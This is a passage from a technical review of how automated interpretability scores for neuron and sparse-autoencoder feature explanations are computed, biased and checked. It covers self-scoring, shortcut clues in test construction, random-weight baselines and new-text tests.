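Rewriting raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer that Liu and colleagues tested, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama. However, they compared the final descriptions only with the versions before rewriting, which had no comparable selection among candidates. Picking the best of up to 40 candidates would probably have raised the score even if the feedback had been useless. A fairer baseline would be the best of 40 candidates written without feedback. The method also differs from OpenAI's revisions because its prompt gives GPT-4o old descriptions and their scores, but no counterexamples. The prompt therefore indicates which descriptions are poor, but not which text they get wrong.

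A list of descriptions needs a different test from a single description. Liu and colleagues set out to score each description on the excerpts in its own group, but by that standard a neuron with 20 clean meanings would score as well as a neuron with one. To measure how well the list explains the neuron, the scorer should read all the descriptions together and predict that the neuron fires when any of them fits. Even a perfect score would not mean the neuron is specific to one concept. In the example above, only 40% of the firings are on dates, however good the list is. Reporting the number of distinct descriptions and the share of firings each one covers would help, because a neuron with shares of 95%, 3% and 2% is much closer to being specific than one with three equal shares.

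### When one model writes and scores

Using one model as both explainer and scorer is convenient, but the two roles then share the same blind spots. Suppose a model describes a feature as "formal connectors" after seeing "therefore" and "hence". When the same model scores the description, it may take the phrase to mean just those words, while another model would also accept "in addition". The description then gets a high score because of an interpretation that other readers don't share.

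Kim and colleagues note that self-preference may have affected their study, in which Llama 70B scored its own explanations and those of two other models. They argue that yes-or-no tests reduce the problem because the scorer doesn't judge the quality of the writing. This should remove a preference for a familiar style, but not a misunderstanding that the explainer and scorer share about what the words cover. Fine-tuning the scorer can create a similar problem. Choi and colleagues warn that their simulator could learn links between descriptions and activations that people would not understand, and so favour descriptions that are less useful to human readers. Ranking 25 candidates with that simulator would then select for those descriptions.

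Lee and colleagues' results may show scorer bias. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to score explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and five of them rated the explanations from 1 to 5. These neurons had all scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's original study.

| Explainer | Prompt | Simulation score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's layout | 0.242 | 3.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text and token list | 0.293 | 4.31 |
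| GPT-4 | OpenAI's layout | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4 | Text and token list | 0.225 | 4.40 |

People rated GPT-4's explanations higher than GPT-3.5's, but GPT-3.5's got higher simulation scores. With OpenAI's layout, GPT-4's ratings were almost a full point higher and its simulation scores were slightly lower. The scorer may have been better at applying explanations from a closely related model, or GPT-4's explanations may have been too subtle for a weaker scorer to use. The neuron samples for the two explainers also differed, and the raters compared prompts rather than explainers, so the comparison is inconclusive. Scoring both sets of explanations with a second model from another family would show whether the ranking depends on the scorer.

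In a full comparison, every scorer scores the explanations written by every explainer. With two models, A and B, each used in both roles, this gives four average scores. The table shows invented values for them.

| | A scores | B scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| B writes | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

A's lead is 0.02 when averaged over both scorers, but would be 0.06 if each model scored only its own explanations. The advantage a model gets from scoring its own explanations is the average of the two same-model scores minus the average of the two mixed ones: (0.80 + 0.74)/2 − (0.70 + 0.72)/2 = 0.06. This calculation cancels out any general difference in how well the models write or how generously they score.

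Published comparisons tend to leave out part of this table. Paulo and colleagues report Llama 70B scoring its own explanations, Llama scoring Claude's, and Claude scoring Llama's. Without Claude scoring its own, we can't calculate a self-scoring advantage. In the hard-negative tests by Delisle and Tan, a Qwen model and a Mistral model scored only each other's explanations. This rules out self-preference, but every change of explainer was also a change of scorer. Qwen's explanations averaged higher scores with random controls, which could be because Qwen writes better explanations or because Mistral is a better scorer.

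If there is no budget for all four combinations, the safest choice is probably to have one model write every explanation and an unrelated model score them all. The absolute scores will still depend on both models, but the scorer cannot favour its own explanations, and differences between groups of neurons will not come from a change of model. Using a third model to score a small sample, along with some human descriptions, would then show whether the ranking of the groups stays the same.

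### Agreement between explainers

Kim and colleagues use agreement between explainers as another check. They collected one explanation per feature from Llama 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, split the explanations into phrases and clustered phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer's phrases share a weight of 1, so a longer explanation doesn't count for more. A cluster keeps its total weight if all three explainers contributed to it, half if two did, and none if only one did. The agreement score is the sum of these adjusted weights divided by three.

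For example, suppose three explainers each write two phrases, and each phrase has a weight of ½. If one phrase from each explainer falls into a shared cluster, that cluster adds 1.5. If two of the remaining phrases also match, their combined weight is 1 and they add 0.5. The last phrase adds nothing, so the agreement is 2/3, or 0.67.

Low agreement suggests that a neuron's score may depend on which explainer wrote the description. The neuron may still be specific, because a capable explainer may have found a pattern that the other two missed. The three explainers in this study also read different selections of excerpts, so some disagreements may have come from the text rather than the models. Giving all three the same excerpts would remove that uncertainty.

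High agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. For one feature, the explainers agreed on "careful examination of records", but a researcher who checked the excerpts found several that did not fit. In another case, the explanations were accurate, but the features themselves were the problem. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activated a separate feature. The researcher noticed the gap only by reading the two features' excerpts side by side.

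## Checking whether a score can be earned without the explanation

The checks so far assume that a scorer needs the explanation to do well. Chen tested this in a preprint by writing rules that ignore both the explanation and the words in the excerpts. The rules use only information that comes from how the test was built, namely a token's position in its excerpt, which tokens are marked, and which excerpt a token belongs to. On several public data sets, the rules scored higher than the language models.

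A multiple-choice exam has the same flaw if the right answer is nearly always C. Some students may still answer correctly because they know the material, but a high mark is no longer evidence of that.

### The peak in the centre

Neuronpedia cuts many of its stored excerpts around the feature's strongest activation. Chen took 500 random features from an SAE on GPT-2 small and found that 91.3% of their activating excerpts, nearly all 17 tokens long, peaked on the centre token. A rule that predicts 1 on the centre token and 0 elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

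The rule's score follows from four quantities. Let π be the share of tokens that are centre tokens, μ_c the average activation on centre tokens, μ_o the average on all other tokens, and σ_a the standard deviation of all the activations. The correlation is then:

r = (μ_c − μ_o) √(π(1 − π)) / σ_a

If a feature has an activation of 10 on the ninth token of each of 20 excerpts and zero everywhere else, including in five controls, then π is 1/17, μ_c is 8, μ_o is 0, σ_a is 2.12, and the rule scores 0.89. The score would be the same whether the feature responded to days of the week or to Arabic script.

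### Marks that differ in place and number

Fuzzing controls have no firings to mark, so the software must choose which tokens to mark, and its choices can give the answer away.

Neuronpedia says its controls have random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as the activating excerpts. In Chen's reconstruction of the code, however, the software uses different rules for the two. In an activating excerpt, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum. The number of tokens it marks in a control is the average number with any activation, rounded up. Activations below the 30% threshold therefore add marks to the controls but not to the activating excerpts, so controls carry 3.6 marks on average and activating excerpts 1.9. The software also resets its random number generator before placing the marks, so they fall at the same positions in all of a feature's controls.

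This makes two simple rules possible. The first is to answer "yes" if a particular token is marked (or, for some software, if it isn't). The second is to answer "yes" unless the excerpt has the same number of marks as controls have. The table gives each rule's balanced accuracy on four sets of items. Language models had already scored the first two sets, and Chen built the other two with the delphi library.

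| Items | Position rule | Mark-count rule | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default setting | 0.978 | 0.944 | none |
| delphi, centred excerpts | 0.491 | 0.935 | none |

For GPT-2, the position rule uses the centre token, and it beat both main scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.864) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.812). It nearly fails on the Gemma excerpts, which are 127 tokens long and can peak anywhere, but there the number of marks is an even better clue. In delphi's default setting, every control has a mark on its 25th token, compared with 4.3% of activating excerpts, so the rule is to answer "yes" when that token is unmarked. Centring the excerpts makes this rule useless, but the controls still have another mark in a fixed place. A rule based on that mark, whose position Chen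 picked after seeing the data, scored 0.994.

The GPT-2 figure of 0.979 relies on reconstructed marks. The stored runs contain each excerpt and the scorer's answer but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from code after inferring which version had been used. A wrong inference would change where the marks fall in the controls. If they fall at random, the centre-mark rule scores 0.880. This is roughly as expected, because 3.6 marks among 17 tokens will include the centre about 21% of the time, and the rule will accept those controls. At 0.880, the rule's average is still above the scorers' 0.838, but it scores higher than they do on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which is not a statistically significant majority. The mark-count rule is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on where the marks fall.

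Chen also derived an upper limit of ½(1 + TV) on the balanced accuracy of any such rule. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference, over all sets of mark patterns, between the probability that an activating excerpt's pattern is in the set and the probability that a control's is. For example, suppose every control has four marks, while 80% of activating excerpts have two and 20% have four. TV is then 0.8 and the limit is 0.90. The rule "yes, unless there are four marks" reaches this limit because it accepts 80% of the activating excerpts and rejects every control. If both kinds of excerpt have the same distribution of marks, the limit is 0.50, which is chance.

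Detection avoids this problem because the scorer sees no marks. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, also centres its excerpts, but it uses them for detection, so neither mark rule can be applied.

### Excerpts that are high or low throughout

Top-and-random scoring contains a clue that involves neither positions nor marks. The top-activating excerpts have higher average activations than the random ones, and a predictor can earn a positive correlation just by knowing which excerpts are which. Chen separates this from skill at picking out tokens by splitting the pooled correlation into two parts:

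r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The symbols are as follows.

- r is the correlation of true and predicted activations over all tokens.
- η is the square root of the share of the activations' variance that comes from differences between excerpt averages. It is 0 if all excerpts have the same average and 1 if activations never vary within an excerpt.
- η̂ is the same quantity for the predictions.
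- r_w is the within-excerpt correlation. To compute it, a researcher subtracts each excerpt's average from its activations and predictions, then correlates what is left over all tokens.
- r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' average activations and their average predictions, with longer excerpts counting for more.

The first term is the part of the score earned within excerpts, and the second is the part earned between them.

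In the toy example from the section on computing a score, the neuron's four excerpts have average activations of 2.5, 2, 0 and 0.5. Differences between these averages account for 17 of the total 143 in squared deviations, so η = √(17/143) = 0.345. A rule that predicts 1 throughout both top excerpts and 0 elsewhere never varies within an excerpt, so η̂ is 1 and the first term is zero. The predicted and actual excerpt averages have a correlation of r_b = 0.97, so the score is 0.97 × 0.345 = 0.33.

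No rule that makes the same prediction for every token in an excerpt can score above η. A predictor that gave each excerpt its true average would score exactly η, which is 0.345 here. For the unit described earlier, whose activation stays high throughout its top excerpts, η is 0.97. The simulator got that same score by separating the two groups of excerpts.

| Prediction for the toy neuron | r | Earned within | Earned between | r_w |
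|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on both strong tokens (narrow description) | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 1 throughout both top excerpts | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | undefined |
| 1 on the third token of every excerpt | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Narrow description, plus 10 throughout the first random excerpt | 0.45 | 0.58 | −0.13 | 0.98 |

The third row is the centre rule for four-token excerpts, and its whole score comes from within excerpts. A high within-excerpt correlation is therefore good evidence only if the positions of the peaks aren't predictable.

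The last row matters more for specificity. There, the simulator wrongly predicts strong activation on every token of a control, and the pooled correlation drops from 0.98 to 0.45. The within-excerpt correlation, r_w, doesn't change because subtracting the excerpt's average removes the error. A researcher who reported only r_w would miss a description that wrongly covers whole controls.

### The simulators on 400 neurons

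OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons together with the scoring excerpts and GPT-4's predictions for every token. Each neuron's file lists the five top-activating excerpts first. Chen sampled 400 neurons and tested a rule that predicts 1 on those five excerpts and 0 on the rest. The rule's average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions, and it did better on 287 of the neurons.

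Chen also ran two newer simulators on the same excerpts and explanations. One was Llama 3.1 8B with OpenAI's original prompt, and the other was Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe announced in September 2026. Jev reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass (*What Can't Jev Decide?*, 2026). Chen used a question type whose options are ordered levels (*Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, 2026). Jev rated how well each token matched the explanation on ten levels, from "nothing to do with the description" to "the strongest possible instance". The prediction for each token was the average level, weighted by probability.

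| Prediction for the 400 neurons | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| True average of each excerpt (η) | 0.288 |
| 1 on the first five excerpts | 0.227 |
| Jev | 0.197 |
| GPT-4 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.125 |
| Jev with shuffled explanations | 0.017 |
| 1 on the centre token of every excerpt | 0.004 |

Jev leads GPT-4 by 0.037 and scored higher on 256 of the 400 neurons. Of that lead, 0.027 comes from between excerpts and only 0.010 from within them. Jev's average prediction varies more from excerpt to excerpt than GPT-4's (η̂ of 0.393 versus 0.296). Jev is also slightly better at picking out tokens (within-excerpt correlation of 0.165 versus 0.143).

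A simulator can still legitimately earn credit for telling top-activating excerpts from random ones. Neither simulator was given labels for the top excerpts, so both had to identify them from the text and the explanation, roughly as a detection scorer does. But recognising that an excerpt has the right topic takes a less exact explanation than predicting which of its tokens activate the neuron, and most of Jev's lead comes from telling excerpts apart.

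Jev's lead also depends on the choice of correlation. With the Spearman correlation, GPT-4 averages 0.083 and Jev 0.074, and the difference is not significant. Jev reads the whole excerpt, while GPT-4 predicted each token from the preceding text only. Chen ruled this out as an unfair advantage by hiding the later text from Jev on 100 neurons, which only lowered its score from 0.185 to 0.182. But TypeSafe doesn't disclose Jev's training data, which could include OpenAI's published activations.

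Jev's ratings also shouldn't be taken literally. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) reports that models of this type may choose an option for its name and ignore its definition. That study used unordered options, but the same mistake could occur with ten numbered levels. The correlation can tolerate some of this error because it mainly needs the ratings to rise and fall with the activations.

### Whether the scorers use the clues

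A rule can outscore a language model even if the model didn't use the same clue. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it could not have followed the rule that scored 0.227, which Chen also devised after seeing the data. GPT-4's within-excerpt correlation of 0.143 is low but well above zero, and the centre rule scores almost zero on these excerpts, so GPT-4 seems to have had some real skill at picking out tokens.

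Chen looked for signs that the fuzzing scorers followed the centre mark. Only items where that clue points to the wrong answer can show this, and each scorer had 16 of them. Eleven were activating excerpts with no mark on the centre token, which a scorer relying on the mark would have rejected. The three scorers accepted nine, nine and ten of them. The other five were controls with a mark on the centre token, which such a scorer would have accepted, but all three scorers rejected all five.

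The number of marks is harder to rule out as a cue. The scorers did better on features for which the mark-count rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have used the extra marks, or features that fire sharply on one or two tokens may be easier both to explain and to tell apart from controls by counting marks.

An experiment by Paulo and colleagues supports the view that scorers use the explanation rather than just following the marked tokens. When they gave their scorers random explanations, the median fuzzing score fell to 0.51, compared with about 0.76 for real ones. A scorer that followed only the marks would have kept a high score. The experiment can't rule out that the marks sway a scorer only when the explanation is plausible.

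Someone comparing neurons mainly needs to know whether the clues change which ones look best. Chen preregistered a test of this, using Jev's simulation scores for 49 features. Each feature had one score on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts and another on new excerpts that Chen cropped at random positions from ordinary web text. Chen would conclude that the clues did harm if the scores on centred excerpts followed the centre rule's scores more closely than they followed the scores on the new excerpts.

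The rank correlation was higher with the new excerpts (0.732) than with the centre rule (0.512), so the test did not show that the clue reorders the features. The test would also have missed a small effect. On synthetic rankings, it detected harm only when the centre clue made up at least 60% of the mixture. One SAE and 49 features are too few to show that rankings are safe in general.

Chen also checked whether the clue changes which explanation scores highest for a feature. Each of the 49 features had at least two published explanations, and for 36 features the same explanation scored highest in both sets. The disagreements are weak evidence that the clue matters, because two random halves of the same set disagreed about as often.

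Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the centred excerpts to 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower (this is the drop mentioned in the section on excerpt length). But the new excerpts are also longer (64 tokens instead of 17), and a larger share of them is random text (a half instead of a fifth). Those differences could explain the whole drop. For example, a simulator that finds one firing in every activating excerpt and wrongly predicts a firing on 1% of the other tokens would score 0.91 on the old excerpts and 0.66 on the new ones.

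The clues seem to be a bigger problem when researchers train a scorer on excerpts that contain them. Chen trained a small text encoder on Neuronpedia's excerpts for 360 features, and it scored 0.526 on unseen features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. Some of that score may come from learning which words tend to activate features in general, since the model could still read the text. But the version with explanations fell 63%, to 0.193, on the randomly cropped excerpts, while Jev fell 31%. Researchers who fine-tune a simulator, as Choi and colleagues did, should therefore test it on excerpts cut differently from its training excerpts.

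### How to check a score

A researcher can remove some of the clues when building the test and measure the rest afterwards.

1. **Crop at random.** For each firing, draw its position in the excerpt at random, with every position equally likely, and cut the excerpt from a longer text. The activations should come from a run that includes the beginning-of-sequence token. It is worth plotting where the peaks end up, because Chen's first attempt left too many near the two ends and had to be thrown away. In the final set, the centre rule scored 0.003 and the best single position for all features scored 0.015.

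2. **Match the marks.** For fuzzing, copy the marks from a random activating excerpt of the same feature and length onto each control. If there are equally many excerpts of both kinds and each pattern is copied once, every rule that reads only the marks will score exactly 0.50. Chen derived this method but did not build or test such items, so it isn't known how much the scores of language models would change.

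3. **Shuffle the explanations.** Give each neuron the explanation of another neuron, and keep the excerpts and the scorer the same. If the score hardly changes, the scorer isn't using the explanation.

4. **Find the best explanation-free rule.** Run simple rules based on position, marks and excerpt order on the same items, and report the highest result next to the scorer's. The rules should be fixed in advance, since the best of many rules chosen afterwards will look better than it is.

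5. **Split the correlation.** Report r_w and the two parts of the score along with r. Random cropping has to come first, because a position rule earns its score within excerpts.

Shuffling the explanations is the most direct test of whether the scorer uses them. On Chen's 400 neurons, shuffling lowered Jev's score from 0.197 to 0.017. *CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating explanations of neurons in image models, used a similar check on 50 output neurons whose correct labels were known. Those labels scored high, and randomly chosen ones scored low. Shuffling can also expose a scorer that doesn't work. Two small open models of Jev's type averaged 0.012 and 0.000 with the correct explanations and did no better than with shuffled ones. Without the shuffled comparison, their low scores could have been mistaken for evidence that the neurons had no pattern.

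Even a vague explanation can easily outscore a random one, however. If a neuron fires only on dates, the description "numbers" will score far above a description of legal language. Swapping explanations between neurons that respond to similar text, such as dates and prices, would show whether the scorer uses the details of each explanation.

Chen counts a score as evidence for an explanation only if it is higher than the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, and if it falls to that level or below when the explanations are shuffled. The table applies this standard to the randomly cropped excerpts, with the centred ones for comparison.

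| | Centred excerpts | Randomly cropped excerpts | Randomly cropped, shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.478 | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Centre rule | 0.720 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

On the centred excerpts, both simulators score lower than a rule that uses no information about the features. A score of 0.478 on those excerpts is therefore weak evidence about the explanation, since the rule gets 0.720 without one. The simulators may still have used the explanations, and the last two columns show that they can read them.

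On the randomly cropped excerpts, Jev clearly passes. Its score of 0.331 is also above the average η of 0.166, and about 0.285 of it comes from within excerpts. Llama's result is less convincing. A rule that uses the true activations to pick the best position for each feature averages 0.171, and Llama beat it on only 25 of the 49 features. The rule is unusable in practice because it needs the answers in advance, but it shows how high a position can score by luck when a feature has only ten excerpts. Using more excerpts per feature would lower the rule's average and make a score of 0.194 easier to interpret.

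## Checking a high score against random baselines and new text

If a score drops sharply when researchers shuffle the explanations, the scorer must be using them. A high score may still be weak evidence about the neuron, because a unit with random weights might score just as high, or the explanation might fail on text that the scoring sample left out. Researchers check for these problems by scoring random units alongside real ones and by writing new text to test the explanations.

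### Random directions in BERT

The language model BERT represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron, although strictly the numbers are coordinates of the last layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. They took the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest value on a coordinate, and two annotators looked for a shared pattern, such as a topic or a phrase.

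One control was a random direction, a sum of all 768 coordinates with random weights. The annotators again saw its ten highest-activating sentences. The other control was a random set of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether the sentences they saw were random or top-activating.

| Ten sentences shown | Number annotated | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
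| Highest on one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The random sentences rule out the possibility that the annotators saw patterns everywhere, but only because both annotators had to agree. At least one of them saw a pattern in 52% of the random sets.

A pattern in the top sentences doesn't show that a coordinate is a meaningful unit, because almost any direction through BERT's vectors, including a random one, produces such a pattern. The study found no sign of a difference between coordinates and random directions, but with so few sets it could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points.

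### Why the pattern changes with the corpus

The researchers used four corpora: questions from Quora, passages from a question-answering data set based on Wikipedia, other Wikipedia text, and novels. On the Quora corpus, the top sentences for coordinate 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had only one of these three corpora would have written a confident description that was wrong for the other two.

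Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four corpora. The average may be based on few coordinates, because the 25 sets in the table are spread over the corpora and a comparison requires several sets for the same coordinate.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the effect to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space, and a linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours that share a topic. In another corpus, the furthest sentences lie in a different region and share a different topic. The annotators saw real similarities, but these applied only to a small part of one corpus.

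Unusual sentences add to the effect. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. The changing patterns remained after the researchers removed the most distant 10%, so unusual sentences are only part of the cause.

Some coordinates have a meaning that holds across corpora. In 1.9% of pairs of a common word and a coordinate, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the coordinate in all four corpora. If the orderings were random and independent, this would happen in fewer than one pair in a million. Top sentences are a poor way to find such meanings because a sentence usually involves several concepts.

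One precaution is to collect top-activating excerpts from at least two very different corpora and test the description from each on the other. A different pattern in the second corpus can't always be dismissed as weak firing, because the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in 38% of the comparisons between two corpora.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the whole model instead of one direction. They trained SAEs on several versions of each Pythia model, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the model's input.

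| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised except embeddings | Random | Trained |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random, fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

The two randomised versions used new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features sampled from each SAE, then scored those explanations, mainly by fuzzing.

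In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues note that this fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The noise control helps explain the high scores. Its layers are fully trained, but the word "papers" gets a different vector each time, so an SAE can't learn to recognise it. In a random network with fixed embeddings, "papers" always gets the same vector, and enough of that vector passes through the random layers for the SAE to identify the word. One feature from a step-0 model fires on "papers" in sentences about sandpaper, academic writing and vehicle documents. Another fires on "trainers", whether the word refers to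 tennis coaches, simulators or running shoes.

The control also shows that the pipeline does not give high scores to everything. This is some evidence that the scorer did not rely on the marks in fuzzing, because a scorer that did would probably have scored well on the noise control too.

Heap and colleagues had expected trained models to have more abstract features, so they also measured how many different tokens each feature fires on. They added up a feature's activation on each token across its top examples, then computed the entropy of each token's share of the total. The entropy is 0 if all the activation is on one token and ln 4, about 1.39, if it is spread equally over four.

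The entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. The random models' high-entropy features also tended to have low scores. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well, a difference the average score did not show.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness. The feature for "the" in mathematical writing has an entropy of 0, even though the feature depends on the subject of the text. A feature that fires on ten spellings of one name has a high entropy without being abstract.

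Their examples also include a random feature that is more specific than its explanation suggests. It fires on "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but the explainer described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A low score for that explanation would reflect the explainer's mistake.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Another approach keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the features' decoder directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on three layers from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one part fixed or restricted:

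- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns only the decoder and the thresholds for firing.

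The table compares the random baselines with a fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 12 of Gemma. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as a city's country, without altering others.

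| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability test used a sample of 200 features per SAE. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 top-activating excerpts, then used the description to separate 50 excerpts that activated the feature from 50 random ones that did not. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, with one training run each. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

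No single baseline matches the fully trained SAE on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong, partly because their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure. For example, the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder and the probing score from the frozen decoder.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for specificity because it is the only one where the directions that determine the firings are random. If about 70% of its features scored 0.7 or less, its average can't be much above 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. The interpretability score therefore separated random firing patterns from learned ones. But about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. A scorer that guessed on 100 excerpts would almost never get more than 70 right, so some random directions must have patterns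 that a short description can capture.

The soft-frozen result, 0.88, is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because the encoder was free to learn when each feature should fire, and the scorer tests only that. Even the decoder had considerable freedom. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95, probing and editing scores fell only slightly, but Korznikov and colleagues report no interpretability scores at those limits.

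The probing result may partly come from selection. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Selection could also inflate the specificity of a "weekday neuron" if a researcher searches a model for the best one and then measures it on the excerpts used in the search. Measuring its specificity on new excerpts would give a fairer figure.

One objection to the study is that SAEs may represent a concept with a group of features, so individual features need not be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time. They also repeated the probing test with the five best features, and the trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3.0% to 7.9%.

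### What the random baselines say about the score

The specificity scores may still be correct despite these results. A feature that fires only on "papers" is specific to that word even if the network was never trained, so a high score for it is correct. Text contains many simple patterns, such as the identity of each word, and random weights don't erase them.

The baselines do undermine the inference from a high average score to the claim that the model has learned the concepts in question. But Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of evaluation, not of SAEs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a feature can be easy to describe in words even if the network does not use it.

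How high a random baseline scores also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in language tend to be rare and tied to particular words, while useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be rare. If so, random baselines will score highest where the input already separates the concepts.

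Harder controls might not lower the random models' scores. The description "the word 'papers'" is easy to check against any excerpt, including one about journals or documents. Descriptions of abstract features leave more room for error, so harder controls could reduce a trained model's lead. A better comparison would score random and trained features with similar entropies, which would show whether training adds features that respond to varied wording with a specific meaning.

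### Sentences that test the explanation

Random baselines can't show whether a particular description is right. To test that, Huang and colleagues built two kinds of new test sentence for each of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, about 18% of those whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's study.

1. **Text that fits the explanation.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases covered by the explanation and put each into a sentence. If the explanation is right, the neuron should fire on all of them.
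2. **Text that activates the neuron.** The researchers searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covers them. If the explanation is right, it should cover all of them.

They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones. For explanations about spelling they used a program, because GPT-3.5 receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

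The test can catch explanations that are too broad, such as "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities". The neuron with this explanation fires on "themselves" in "They blamed themselves" but not on "herself" in "She prepared herself for the interview".

The mean precision and recall given in the first section, 0.64 and 0.50, combine into an F1 of 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired each explanation with a random neuron from a layer, the F1 was 0.00. This baseline serves the same purpose as shuffling explanations, and it shows that descriptions of the wrong neuron score zero on the test. It is easy to beat, though, because a random neuron will seldom fire on the phrases the explanation covers.

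Precision is easier to interpret than recall, because recall depends on how many sentences the researchers include that activate the neuron but don't fit the explanation. If 13 of the 20 phrases that fit the explanation activate the neuron, precision is 0.65 however many non-fitting sentences the test includes. Recall is 0.50 if 13 non-fitting sentences also activate the neuron, but 0.33 if 26 do.

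They also counted any activation above zero as a firing. The original score depends mostly on strong activations, so weak firings probably explain some of the gap between a score of 0.8 and a recall of 0.50. Repeating the test at several thresholds would show how much.

Within this group, neurons with higher original scores did no better on the new text (the correlation between the original score and the F1 was −0.1). So a neuron that scored 0.95 won't necessarily have a more accurate description than one that scored 0.85. All 300 neurons had scored between 0.8 and 1, though, so the original score may still be informative across its full range.

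### Several neurons and swapped activations

Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons, in case the concept was spread over several neurons with similar explanations. They trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the neurons' activations whether the text fits the explanation. The table gives the mean F1.

| Neurons | Chosen by explanation | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
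| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

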